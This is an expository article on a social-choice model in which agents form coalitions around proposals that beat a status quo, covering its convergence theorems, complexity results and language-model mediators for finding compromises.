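# Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon on deliberative coalition formation to change the status quo

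## The model: proposals, a status quo and coalitions

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. Most of it starts from a fixed list of options, which voters rank or approve, and theorists ask which voting rule makes the best use of the ballots. Someone must first write that list, a power that parliaments call the right of initiative and that an informal online community may have no rules for. Edith Elkind, Davide Grossi, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon modelled this earlier stage, in which a group looks for an option worth voting on. In their model, people form coalitions around proposals they prefer to the status quo, and the coalitions break up and recombine as new proposals appear. Elkind and her colleagues ask under what conditions this process ends at the proposal with the largest possible support.

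Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon developed the idea from discussions at a computer science seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in summer 2019. They then worked at Oxford, Groningen and Amsterdam, the Weizmann Institute and Ben-Gurion University. In January 2020 they posted a preprint titled *Egalitarian Deliberative Decision Making*, later renamed *Deliberative Coalition Formation* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2021). In it they looked for a proposal that a majority would prefer to the status quo, and proved that deliberation succeeds in "amicable" spaces. Roughly, a space is amicable if, whenever three or more coalitions remain, either two of them can unite or one can win over part of another. For other spaces they added "regret" transitions, in which some members of a coalition reconsider and split off to support a different proposal.

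The conference version, *United for Change* by Elkind, Grossi and colleagues (2021), appeared in May in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. The journal version, *United for change* (2024), appeared in November in *Social Choice and Welfare*. It no longer uses regrets, and its target is the most widely approved proposal, whether or not a majority approves it. It also adds agreements among more than two coalitions, and results for two kinds of space outside ordinary geometry: trees, and lists of yes-or-no issues.

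Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon have in mind platforms such as LiquidFeedback and Polis, where participants submit proposals or statements and others approve or reject them. The journal article closes a special issue on deliberation and voting. The issue's editors, Cozic and Roy (2024), describe the usual relation between the two in their *Introduction*: "we first talk, then, if we can't reach a consensus, we vote". The model covers the talking stage, after which a proposal with enough support could go to a formal vote.

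### Agents, proposals and approval

The model has a set X of proposals, possibly infinite, which includes the status quo r. It also has a set V of n agents, each with an ideal point, the arrangement she would choose if she could have anything. Proposals and ideal points lie in a common metric space, with a distance ρ between any two points. The distance is zero only from a point to itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

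An agent v approves a proposal x if x lies strictly closer to her ideal point than the status quo does:

ρ(v, x) < ρ(v, r)

An agent whose ideal point is equally far from a proposal and the status quo sides with the status quo. The four ingredients (X, V, r, ρ) make up a deliberation space. In the plane, with ordinary straight-line distance, an agent approves every proposal inside the circle that is centered on her ideal point and passes through r.

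The set X of available proposals need not fill the whole space. It may be a short list of points in the plane, and an agent's ideal point need not be among them. Distance determines whether an agent approves a proposal, but Elkind and colleagues do not expect her to use it to compare two proposals that she approves.

A small example, with positions from the journal version, has six agents, a status quo r at (0, 0) and three proposals: a at (−3, 3), b at (3, 3) and p at (0, 3).

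| Agent | Ideal point | Distance to r | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to p | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | (−3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 | 6 | 3 | a, p |
| v2 | (−3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 6.08 | 3.16 | a, p |
| v3 | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 6 | 0 | 3 | b, p |
| v4 | (3, 4) | 5 | 6.08 | 1 | 3.16 | b, p |
| v5 | (−4, 0) | 4 | 3.16 | 7.62 | 5 | a |
| v6 | (4, 0) | 4 | 7.62 | 3.16 | 5 | b |

The maximum approval m∗ is the largest number of agents who approve any single proposal other than r, and M∗ is the set of proposals that reach this number. Proposals a and b have three approvers each and p has four, so m∗ = 4 and M∗ contains only p.

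Both depend on what X contains. If every point of the plane is a possible proposal, p is no longer the best, because (−1, 2) wins over v1 to v5. Of these, v3 prefers it by the smallest margin, being 4.12 away from it and 4.24 from the status quo. No point can win over all six, because v5 and v6 are 8 apart and each supports only proposals less than 4 away. So in the full plane m∗ = 5.

### Coalitions, transitions and success

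A coalition is a pair (C, p), where C is a set of agents and p is a proposal that all of them approve and support. The one exception is that agents who approve nothing in X may form a coalition for the status quo. Everyone else starts out supporting some change, even if alone. This assumes that anyone who would like some available change can name one at the outset, and Elkind et al. concede in the journal version that the assumption may be too strong. Real participants might well support the status quo at first and discover that they prefer something else only when they see a coalition form around it.

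A coalition structure assigns each agent to exactly one coalition. Separate coalitions may support the same proposal. A transition is a permitted step from one structure to another: one agent changes coalition, a whole coalition joins another and supports its proposal, two coalitions merge behind a new proposal, or some members of two coalitions unite behind a compromise proposal and leave the dissenters behind. A deliberation is a sequence of transitions that continues as long as any transition is possible. If it ends, it ends at a terminal structure, from which no transition is possible.

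The deliberation succeeds if it stops and the terminal structure contains a coalition (C, p) where p belongs to M∗ and C has m∗ members. Since everyone in C approves p, a coalition of that size must contain all of p's approvers. They need not be a majority, and in a badly divided group m∗ may be well under half.

Suppose v1, v2 and v5 start in a coalition for a, and v3, v4 and v6 in a coalition for b. If agents can only move one at a time between existing coalitions, nobody moves, because no agent approves the other coalition's proposal. The structure is terminal and the deliberation has failed, since it leaves two coalitions of three when four agents could have agreed on p. If somebody suggests p and those who approve it can leave together, v1 to v4 form a coalition of four, while v5 stays with a and v6 with b. This is a success if a, b and p are the only alternatives to the status quo,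 but in the full plane the four could still bring in v5 by moving to (−1, 2).

### What the agents want

The model rests on two assumptions about behaviour. The agents seek consensus, meaning that they want to work together to find a proposal with large support. They are also myopic, in that each step looks good to the people who take it and nobody works out what others will do next. Each agent wants her coalition to be as large as possible, provided that she prefers its proposal to the status quo.

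Agent v1 gives up her ideal point, proposal a, to join a larger coalition. She and two others support a, but she moves to p, which is 3 units away, because p has four supporters and is still closer to her than the status quo, which is 4.24 units away. She would have done the same for a proposal 4.2 units away. In the 2021 draft, the motive was a desire to get behind a winning proposal. The journal version refers to consensus instead, but either motive favours the larger coalition.

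The agents in this model are more accommodating than most real people. Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon deliberately leave out agents who would rather have a small group behind a proposal they love, and agents who misreport what they approve. They present their results as showing what can prevent agreement even when agreement is the agents' main aim. On this reading, the failures are the informative results. Bad faith cannot explain them, so one has to look at the proposals available or at the kinds of agreement the group can negotiate.

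Myopia can also block agreement, so the model is not a best case in every respect. Imagine five people behind one proposal and four behind another. All five would accept the other group's proposal, but the four would not accept theirs. If people move one at a time and never to a smaller group, nobody moves, because the first of the five to leave would be joining a group of four. If one of the five looked a step further ahead, she would move anyway, because her arrival would make the other group larger and give her old companions reason to follow.

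### Three neighbouring models

A successful deliberation finds a winner, possibly tied, of an approval election over every proposal in X except r. In an approval election, each voter marks every option she finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. According to the journal version, the deliberation process differs from such an election in two ways. No central authority collects every agent's verdict on every proposal, and each agent supports one proposal at a time, so she need not know what else X contains.

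This matters more when X is large. In the six-agent example with three proposals, an election takes only 18 yes-or-no answers, so there is little reason to do anything else. With 20 yes-or-no issues, there are over a million possible packages, too many for anyone to mark on a ballot. The 2020 preprint included a central method for large or infinite spaces, which finds well-supported proposals for small subgroups and combines them into results for the whole group. The method requires each agent to describe her entire approval set in some compact form, and unions and intersections of those sets must be easy to compute. Elkind and colleagues did not think voters could generally do this, and kept the method as a point of comparison.

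The moves draw heavily on hedonic games, a standard model of how groups form, in which each agent cares only about who is in her own coalition. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) uses a running example with three agents who all like pairs best and would rather be alone than in a group of three. Agent 1 prefers pairing with 2 to pairing with 3, agent 2 prefers 3 to 1, and agent 3 prefers 1 to 2. Whichever pair forms, one member would rather pair with the agent left out, who would accept, so the agents can keep changing partners forever.

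Agents in the deliberation model care about the size of their coalition and the proposal it supports, not about who else is in it. For example, agents v1 to v4 can form a coalition around p but not around a, because v3 and v4 do not approve a. Group activity selection is more similar to this model. In it, people form groups to do something together and care about what the activity is.

Models of opinion dynamics also differ in that agents' opinions change. The statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the best-known one in 1974. In each period, every agent replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' opinions, using weights that never change (Wolitzky 2022, *Lecture 5* of an MIT course on networks). If v1 starts at (−3, 3) and v3 at (3, 3), and each gives equal weight to herself and the other, both hold the opinion (0, 3) after one period.

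That point is p, the proposal they also agree on in the deliberation model. But in that model, v1's ideal point is still (−3, 3) and v3's is still (3, 3) when they support p. Each accepts a proposal 3 units from her ideal point because the status quo is further away. Even the preprint's regret transitions, which were meant to represent people changing their minds, left ideal points unchanged, because an agent could switch only to a proposal she already approved.

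## Four ways to form a coalition, and when each is enough

Whether a deliberation finds the most widely approved proposal depends on which moves the agents can make and where the available proposals lie. Elkind and colleagues study four main kinds of move, from one person changing sides to a deal that splits two coalitions. They use these moves to grade how much negotiating skill agents need in each kind of space, and do not claim that real groups often make them. In the table, n is the number of agents, and "enough" means that the deliberation always succeeds, whatever the starting coalitions and the order of moves.

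| Transition | Any set of points on a line | Tree | Every point of the plane, or of a space with more dimensions | Finite set of points in three dimensions | Most steps possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | can fail | can fail | can fail | can fail | n² |
| Follow | enough | can fail | can fail | can fail | n − 1 |
| Merge | enough | enough | can fail | can fail | n − 1 |
| Compromise | enough | enough | enough | can fail | nⁿ |

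### One agent at a time

In a single-agent transition, one agent leaves her coalition for another that is at least as large and whose proposal she approves. Her arrival adds one member, so she always ends up in a larger coalition than the one she left.

These moves cannot go on forever. To see why, square the size of every coalition and add up the squares. When an agent leaves a coalition of x members for one of y members, with y at least as large as x, the sum changes by

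(x − 1)² + (y + 1)² − x² − y² = 2 + 2(y − x)

Each move raises the sum of the squared coalition sizes by at least 2. The sum cannot exceed n², its value when all n agents are together, so the moves must end within n² steps. If agents could also move to smaller coalitions, they might cycle forever.

But single-agent moves can stop too early, even on a line. Put the status quo at 0 and let ten agents form three coalitions, with three agents at 1, four at 5 and three at −1. Each coalition supports its members' shared ideal point. The four at 5 approve proposal 1, which is 4 away from them while the status quo is 5 away, so proposal 1 has seven approvers. None of the four will move there, because the coalition at 1 has only three members. The three at 1 will not move to 5, which is 4 away from them while the status quo is only 1 away. No agent approves a proposal on the other side of 0, so the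 deliberation ends with the coalitions unchanged. Making every point on the line available would not help, since single agents only move between proposals that already have a coalition.

### Whole coalitions on a line

In a follow transition, a whole coalition joins another and adopts its proposal, which all the newcomers must approve. Each transition reduces the number of coalitions by one, so a sequence of them has at most n − 1 steps. A sequence that includes single-agent moves still has at most n² steps, because joining two coalitions also raises the sum of the squared coalition sizes.

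The ten agents can now succeed. The four at 5 join the three at 1 as a group, which puts all seven approvers of proposal 1 in one coalition. Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon prove that this always works on a line, whichever points of the line are available as proposals (Theorem 1). An agent at v approves a proposal p to the right of 0 exactly when v is greater than p/2, so everyone who approves the further of two proposals on the same side of 0 also approves the nearer one. If two coalitions support proposals to the right of 0, the one whose proposal is further from 0 can therefore always join the other.

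So when no moves remain, there is at most one coalition on each side, plus perhaps one for the status quo. If a most-approved proposal lies on the right, all its approvers have ideal points on the right, so they are all in the one coalition there. That coalition has m∗ members, and the deliberation has succeeded.

The theorem depends on the definition allowing a larger coalition to join a smaller one. If only the smaller coalition could join the larger, which may seem more natural, the ten agents would get stuck again, because the three at 1 do not approve proposal 5. The four at 5 do gain by joining the three at 1 together, since they go from a group of four to a group of seven.

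### Merging behind a new proposal

In the plane, two coalitions may have no reason to follow each other even when they could agree on a third proposal. In the six-agent example with only v1 to v4 present, v1 and v2 support proposal a, v3 and v4 support b, and neither pair approves the other's proposal, so no single-agent or follow transitions are possible. All four agents approve p, at (0, 3), but nobody has proposed it.

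A merge transition solves this by letting two coalitions unite behind any proposal that all their members approve, including one that neither supported before. The model doesn't specify who thinks of the proposal. It could be a member or an outside mediator.

Merges are enough whenever the space is a tree, a network without loops in which the distance between two points is the length of the only route between them (Theorem 2). Follow transitions are not always enough, even on a small tree. Suppose the status quo r is linked to u1, u1 is also linked to u2 and u3, and every link has length 1. One agent's ideal point is u2, another's is u3, and each supports her own ideal point. Each is 2 away from both the other's proposal and the status quo, so neither will follow the other. Both approve u1, which is only 1 away from each of them, so they can merge there.

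The general reason is that, for any two proposals in a tree, either one group of approvers contains the other or the groups have no member in common. An agent approves a proposal p exactly when the route from r to her ideal point shares more than half of the route from r to p. The approvers of p are therefore all the agents whose ideal points lie beyond the halfway point on the way to p.

Let p be a most-approved proposal. Any coalition that contains one of p's approvers supports some proposal q, and that agent approves both p and q. One proposal's approvers must therefore include all of the other's. No proposal has more approvers than p, so everyone who approves q also approves p. All such coalitions could then merge around p. When no merge is possible, only one of them is left, and it contains all m∗ approvers of p.

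In the plane, groups of approvers can partly overlap, and merges can fail. Suppose v5 is back at (−4, 0), in the coalition for a, and v6 is at (4, 0), in the coalition for b. Agents v1, v2 and v5 approve a, while v1 to v4 approve p. The two groups share v1 and v2, but neither contains the other. The coalitions cannot merge at p because v5 and v6 do not approve it. They cannot merge at any other point either, because v5 and v6 lie in opposite directions from the status quo and approve no point in common.

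### Compromise: leaving dissenters behind

A compromise transition does not need everyone's approval. Someone suggests a proposal to two coalitions, and all the members who approve it form a new coalition while the others stay where they are. The new coalition must be larger than each of the original two, since otherwise some members would leave for a coalition no larger than their own.

The sum of squares no longer shows that the process stops, because a compromise can leave it unchanged or reduce it. In the six-agent example, it is 3² + 3² = 18 before v1 to v4 leave their coalitions for p, and 4² + 1² + 1² = 18 afterwards. If six people leave two coalitions of five, with two staying behind in each, it falls from 50 to 44. Elkind and her colleagues instead list the coalition sizes from largest to smallest and compare the lists in dictionary order, by the first place where they differ. The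 list (4, 1, 1) ranks above (3, 3) because 4 is greater than 3. Every compromise creates a coalition larger than the two it draws from, so the list always moves up and no coalition structure can occur twice. This proves that the process ends, but only within a very large limit of nⁿ steps, which is 46,656 for six agents.

### Why compromises succeed in the plane

If every point in a Euclidean space of any dimension is available as a proposal, compromises between two coalitions always lead to success (Theorem 3). In *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation*, Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg contrast this with lists of yes-or-no issues, for which such compromises may not be enough. The proof handles the case of two coalitions separately from the case of three or more, excluding any coalition that supports the status quo from these numbers.

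If two coalitions are left and neither has m∗ members, the deliberation has not ended (Lemma 1). The m∗ agents who approve a most-approved proposal are all in these two coalitions, so a compromise can bring them together in a coalition larger than either. This holds in any space. In the six-agent example with the whole plane available, the coalitions for a and b have three members each, and m∗ is 5. Agents v1 to v5 all approve the proposal (−0.5, 1), so they can form a coalition around it in one step. If only one coalition is left, it already contains everyone who approves any proposal.

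With three or more coalitions, some compromise is always possible (Lemma 2). Suppose that v1 to v4 have gathered at (0, 3), leaving v5 and v6 on their own. An agent approves (0, 3) exactly when her ideal point is above the horizontal line at height 1.5, halfway between that proposal and the status quo. All four members therefore lie well above the horizontal line through the status quo. That line can rotate about the status quo by a small angle α in either direction and still have all four above it.

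Tilting the line anticlockwise by about 27 degrees gives y = x/2, and v5, at (−4, 0), is now above the line as well. A short step from the status quo towards the five agents, at right angles to this line, leads to (−0.5, 1). This proposal is closer to all five than the status quo is, so v5 joins the other four. The same step works whenever a member of another coalition lies above one of the two tilted lines. The new coalition contains all of the largest coalition and at least one more agent, so it is larger than both coalitions it came from.

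If no such agent exists, everyone in the other coalitions lies below both tilted lines, inside a wedge that has its tip at the status quo and opens away from the largest coalition. The angle of the wedge is π − 2α, which is less than 180 degrees, so a proposal a short step into the wedge can be closer than the status quo to everyone in any two of those coalitions, and the two can merge. For instance, if v5 and v6 were at (−1, −4) and (1, −4), each supporting her own ideal point, they could unite around (0, −1). The argument holds with this angle, but the published proof gives it as 2π − 2α. That must be a slip, because a wedge that wide would nearly surround the status quo and could contain people in opposite directions from it.

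A deliberation with three or more coalitions can therefore always continue. But every deliberation must end, and when it does, at most two coalitions for change are left, one of which has m∗ members. In the example, v1 to v5 end up in one coalition and v6 is alone.

The proof also gives a fairly short route to success. Whenever it needs a move with three or more coalitions present, at least one of the two coalitions involved joins the new one in full. Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon call this a subsume transition. If a coalition of s members joins in full, along with k of the t members of another, the sum of squares rises by

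2k(s + k − t)

The new coalition has s + k members and must be larger than t, so the rise is at least 2. The group can therefore make subsume transitions until no more are possible, which takes at most n² steps. If it has not succeeded by then, only two coalitions remain, and one ordinary compromise gathers all m∗ approvers. The total is at most n² + 1 steps, or 37 for six agents, but this limit applies only if the group makes its moves in this order.

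### The winning proposal can be a very small change

All three theorems rely on proposals close to the status quo. On a line, the coalition with the farther proposal joins the one with the nearer proposal. On a tree where every point is available, any coalitions on the same branch can merge at the branch's closest point to the status quo. In the plane, each new proposal in the proof is a short step from the status quo.

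With the status quo at the origin, an agent with ideal point v approves p when |v − p|² is less than |v|². Multiplying out gives

|p|² < 2⟨v, p⟩

Here |p| is the distance of p from the status quo, and ⟨v, p⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Moving the proposal straight towards the status quo, to a fraction t of its original distance, multiplies the left side by t² and the right side by t, so the left side shrinks more. Everyone who approved p therefore still approves the smaller change, and others may start to. The proposals below, from the six-agent example, all lie in the same direction from the status quo.

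| Proposal | Distance from the status quo | Approvers |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 4) | 4.47 | v1, v2 |
| (−1.5, 3) | 3.35 | v1, v2, v4, v5 |
| (−1, 2) | 2.24 | v1 to v5 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 1.12 | v1 to v5 |
| (−0.05, 0.1) | 0.11 | v1 to v5 |

When every point is available, some most-approved proposal lies arbitrarily close to the status quo. Elkind and her colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definition of approval. The maximum m∗ is the largest number of agents whose ideal points lie on one side of a line through the status quo (or of a plane through it, in three dimensions). A larger change may win as many approvals, as (−1, 2) does here. But the agents care only about the size of their coalition once they approve its proposal, so nothing in the model favours (−1, 2) over a change a twentieth of its size.

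### When the right proposals are missing

Theorem 3 fails if the small steps are not available. The proof still works if proposals must have rational coordinates, since there is a rational point close to any point one needs, but it does not work if proposals must come from an arbitrary finite list. According to Elkind and colleagues, at least some agents must be able to formulate nuanced compromises.

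They demonstrate the problem with nine agents and six proposals in three-dimensional space. Four coalitions have two members each and a fifth has one. The remaining proposal, p, has five approvers, one in each coalition. The following positions produce the same pattern, with the status quo at (0, 0, 0) and p at (0, 0, 2).

| Coalition's proposal | Member who does not approve p | Member who approves p |
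|---|---|---|
| a (2, 0, 0) | v1 (2, 0, 0) | v5 (2, 0, 2) |
| b (−2, 0, 0) | v2 (−2, 0, 0) | v6 (−2, 0, 2) |
| c (0, 2, 0) | v3 (0, 2, 0) | v7 (0, 2, 2) |
| d (0, −2, 0) | v4 (0, −2, 0) | v8 (0, −2, 2) |
| e (0, 0, 4) | none | v9 (0, 0, 3) |

No agent approves the proposal of any coalition but her own, so two coalitions could compromise only on p. Any two coalitions have only two members between them who approve p, and at least one of those members already belongs to a coalition of two. The new coalition would be no larger than her present one, so no compromise is possible. The deliberation ends with five coalitions even though five agents approve p.

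If every point in the space were available, the coalitions for a and c could start by merging at (1, 1, 0), which all four of their members approve. The best achievable result would also improve, because seven of the nine agents approve (0.5, 0.5, 1). With only the six proposals, the group could still reach p if three coalitions could make a deal together. Agents v5, v6 and v7 would then form a coalition at p, and v8 and v9 could join them one at a time.

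## Finding the next compromise: more parties, hard computation and AI mediators

The nine agents above get stuck because they have only six proposals, none of them a small step from the status quo. Groups that decide a set of yes-or-no issues have a similar shortage of small steps, even if they may propose any combination of answers, because the smallest possible change is switching one answer.

Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon call the space of all answers to d issues a hypercube. A position is a list such as 110, where 1 means yes and 0 means no, and the distance between two positions is the number of issues on which they differ. The status quo is 0 on every issue, so each 1 in a proposal is a change. An agent then approves a proposal exactly when she wants more than half of its changes. For example, an agent at 110 approves 111 because she wants two of its three changes.

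A package of changes can therefore win more support than its parts. Agents at 110, 101 and 011 all approve 111, although each individual change has the support of only two of them. In the plane, by contrast, moving a proposal straight back toward the status quo never loses a supporter.

### When two coalitions are not enough

Compromises between two coalitions always succeed with one or two issues but can fail with three, as in this example with five agents in three coalitions.

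| Agent | Ideal point | Coalition's proposal | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| v2 | 010 | 010 | 010 |
| v3 | 110 | 010 | 100, 010, 110, 111 |
| v4 | 001 | 001 | 001 |
| v5 | 101 | 001 | 100, 001, 101, 111 |

Proposal 100 has the most approvers (v1, v3 and v5), but each is in a different coalition. Any two coalitions could bring together only two of these agents, at least one of whom is already in a coalition of two. Agents v3 and v5 could also form a coalition around 111, but it would again have only two members. If all three coalitions negotiate at once, v1, v3 and v5 form a coalition of three and the deliberation succeeds.

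A deal among up to ℓ coalitions is an ℓ-compromise. Everyone who joins the new coalition must still end up in a larger one than they left. Elkind, Grossi, Shapiro and Talmon define ℓ\*(d) as the smallest ℓ for which such deals always succeed on d issues, and extend the example to prove that it is at least d. One agent wants only the first change and is alone. For each other issue, there is a coalition of d − 1 agents who all want that change, and one of them also wants the first. The first change then has d approvers, one in each coalition. If any coalition stays out of the deal, at most d − 1 approvers can join the new coalition, so it would be no larger than the existing coalitions of d − 1 agents.

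The answer is exactly 3 for three issues, but 5 for four. An example with 214 agents shows the four-issue result. The largest coalition has 120 members, while proposal 0001 has 121 approvers spread over five coalitions, one of which contains a single agent. Without that agent, the new coalition would also have 120 members, and members of the largest coalition would have no reason to move.

There is also an upper limit of 2^(d−1) + (d + 1)/2, which comes from counting how many coalitions can survive. There are 2^d possible ideal points, and agents with the same ideal point end up together because those in the smaller coalition can join the larger. At most d + 1 coalitions can consist of agents who all share one ideal point, so each of the others includes agents from at least two of the 2^d points. If all the surviving coalitions can negotiate together, they can gather every approver of the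 best proposal in one step.

Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg proved in 2022 that the number of coalitions needed grows exponentially with the number of issues, d. Their formula gives 83 coalitions for 82 issues, just above the simple bound of d, but 3,002 coalitions for 136 issues.

| Number of issues | Coalitions that must be able to negotiate at once |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 10 | between 10 and 517 |
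| 20 | between 20 and 524,298 |
| 136 | at least 3,002 |

These are worst cases over groups of any size. Fifty people can form at most fifty coalitions, so they never need a deal among more than fifty. The failures in these examples are also small, since each largest coalition ends up only one agent short. The five agents end with a coalition of two when three was possible, and the 214 agents end with 120 when 121 was possible. Both count as failures only because success is defined as including every approver.

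### Slow deliberations

In the 2020 preprint, Elkind and colleagues could not say whether two-coalition compromises always end within a polynomial number of steps, meaning at most some fixed power of the number of agents, n. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg lowered the general limit from nⁿ to 2ⁿ steps, which is 64 for six agents.

Their proof gives a coalition of s members a score of 2^s, adds up the scores and subtracts the number of coalitions. In the six-agent example in the plane, two coalitions of three total 8 + 8 − 2 = 14. After v1 to v4 leave for p, the total is 16 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 17. Each extra member doubles a coalition's score, and the new coalition has at least one more member than either of the two it came from. Its score alone therefore matches or exceeds their combined scores, and the total rises by at least 1 with every compromise. With n agents, the total can never exceed 2ⁿ − 1.

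They also showed that the number of steps is not always polynomial, which answers the preprint's question. In their Euclidean example, each of n agents has her own axis, sits at distance 1 from the status quo and starts alone. For any set of these agents, some proposal wins the support of exactly that set. The agents can therefore make very wasteful deals. For example, two coalitions of five might form one of six and leave two agents behind in each. If they go on like this, the deliberation takes on the order of 2^(√n/2) steps. The same happens on a suitable hypercube.

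The bound is about 17 steps for 100 agents but about 22 million for 2,500. Yet all the agents in the Euclidean example approve the average of their ideal points, so they could unite in n − 1 merges. The delay comes entirely from the compromises they choose. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg left open whether deliberation is always reasonably quick when the number of dimensions is small and fixed.

### Why good compromises are hard to find

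A well-informed adviser could spare the group these detours, but working out what to advise may be computationally hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) method for solving it would yield fast methods for a large class of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg studied three tasks for an adviser who knows everyone's ideal point.

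| Task | Yes-or-no issues | Euclidean space, every point available |
|---|---|---|
| Find a proposal that everyone approves, if there is one | NP-hard | Fast |
| Find a most-approved proposal | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find the next compromise, if there is one | No fast method unless all NP-hard problems of this kind have one | Same |

To get unanimous support in Euclidean space, where small steps are available, the adviser only needs to find a direction from the status quo that all n agents favor. Finding one is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. If no such direction exists, the adviser must decide whom to leave out, and there are 2ⁿ possible groups to consider.

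On yes-or-no issues, the difficulty of finding a proposal that everyone approves extends to finding a single compromise. Suppose nine people support a proposal together and a tenth is alone. The only coalition larger than nine contains all ten, so the next compromise, if there is one, must be a proposal that everyone approves. A fast method for finding compromises could therefore find a unanimously approved proposal, if one exists, by adding one person at a time.

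In Euclidean space, the short route takes at most n² + 1 steps, and each is easy to compute until only two coalitions for change remain. The last compromise, which takes some members from each coalition, must be hard to compute, because otherwise the whole problem would be easy.

This Euclidean problem is older than the deliberation model. Moving an agent's ideal point straight towards or away from the status quo does not change which side of a line through the status quo she is on, so one can place all the ideal points at distance 1 and look for the hemisphere that contains the most points. Johnson and Preparata studied this "densest hemisphere" problem in 1978, and *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) cites them for the result that it is NP-complete when both the number of points and the number of dimensions can grow. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg gave their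 own proof, which turns a standard problem in logic into positions for agents.

*A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019) proves that even approximate answers to the older problem are hard to find. Even if some hemisphere contains nearly all the points, no fast method is guaranteed to find one with much more than half of them, unless P = NP (that is, unless the hard problems above have fast methods after all). The easy steps of the short route already achieve half, because they leave at most two coalitions for change, and the larger must contain at least half of their combined members. So in the worst case, an adviser with limited computing time can do little better than those steps.

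Real cases may be easier to solve. The same paper describes a fast method that works if the best hemisphere still contains many points when its boundary shifts a little. For deliberation, this means a large coalition is easier to find if its members are not close to indifferent about the direction of change.

The computation is also faster when there are few dimensions. In Euclidean space, the method of Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg takes time polynomial in n^(d+1). With 100 agents, n^(d+1) is 100 million for three dimensions but 10²² for ten. They looked for a method whose running time would have a power of n that does not depend on d, but did not find one. A theorem by Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote (2009), in *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension*, makes such a method very unlikely. The theorem is about satisfying as many linear inequalities as possible,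 and adding a coordinate turns this into a hemisphere problem.

For yes-or-no issues, a computer can try every package. With 20 issues and 100 agents, this takes about 100 million checks of one agent against one package, which a laptop can easily do. The obstacle at that scale is learning what each agent wants.

### A language model as mediator

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, leave the search for compromises to a mediator, a program that suggests proposals to two coalitions at a time. It picks one coalition at random, with odds that can depend on the coalition's distance from the centre of the group, and pairs it with the nearest other coalition. It then suggests the average of their two proposals, weighted by coalition size.

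In the six-agent example with the whole plane available, the coalitions for a and b have three members each, so the mediator would suggest p, the midpoint between a and b. Agents v1 to v4 would accept. Briman and colleagues end the process once a coalition has a majority, so it would stop there and never reach (−1, 2), which five agents approve.

Unlike the original agents, theirs may also move to a smaller coalition, and they sometimes accept a proposal that is worse for them than the status quo. A parameter σ controls how often they accept such proposals. With σ = 1, an agent accepts one about 48% of the time if it is at distance 1 from her ideal point, and less often if it is further away. Some simulations add "coalition discipline", under which members may leave for the new proposal only if enough of their coalition approves it.

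Briman and colleagues tested the mediator on short texts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote an ideal sentence of at most 15 words for each simulated agent on how to deal with global warming. A sentence encoder turned each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, and the angle between two lists determined the distance between the sentences, on a scale from 0 to 2. In each round the mediator prompted GPT-3.5 for ten sentences that combined the sentences of two coalitions, and suggested the one closest to the weighted average of those two sentences. They compared three wordings of this prompt and two simpler mediators.

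| Mediator's suggestion | Mean rounds to a majority |
|---|---|
| Best of ten combined sentences, first prompt | 4.8 |
| Best of ten, second prompt | 5.1 |
| Best of ten, third prompt | 5.5 |
| A single combined sentence | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

The single-sentence mediator used nearly the same prompt as the best mediator, so having ten sentences to choose from saved almost three rounds. But these averages must come from very small groups. Everyone starts alone and each round unites at most two coalitions, so a coalition of five takes at least four rounds. A mean of 4.8 rounds is possible only with about ten agents, the smallest group size in the simulations, and only if half of them count as a majority. With 1,000 agents, the process would need at least 499 rounds.

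Random sentences also reached a majority eventually, which suggests that the simulated agents accepted proposals easily. When agents accepted only proposals better than the status quo and coalitions enforced discipline, some runs had not finished after 10,000 rounds. Runs with all other combinations of settings finished. Discipline also brought the final sentence closer, on average, to its supporters' ideal sentences.

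The simulation gives the mediator every agent's ideal point, which a real mediator would have to learn by asking. It also treats distance between sentences as a measure of preference, which Briman and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in every domain. A sentence in favour of a carbon tax and one against it share most of their words, so they may be close together even though their supporters disagree. Briman and colleagues found the same patterns with GPT-4o Mini. A newer model would probably write better compromises, but the test would still measure the distance between the lists of numbers that represent the sentences.

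If there are more dimensions than agents, some small step from the status quo normally wins everyone's support. With 512 dimensions and about ten agents, the geometry is therefore not the obstacle. The mediator has to find a sentence that corresponds to such a step and that people would accept.

### Mediators for human groups

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator on people in the United Kingdom and published the results in *Science* in October 2024. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. One language model writes candidate group statements from participants' written opinions, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants criticise the leading statement and the system revises it. The system therefore estimates people's preferences from what they write, whereas the simulated mediator is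 given them.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements and rated them above those of human mediators. This is good evidence that a language model can write compromises people like, but we can't draw conclusions about coalition formation from it, because the machine writes one statement for the whole group and participants compare it with another statement, not with a status quo.

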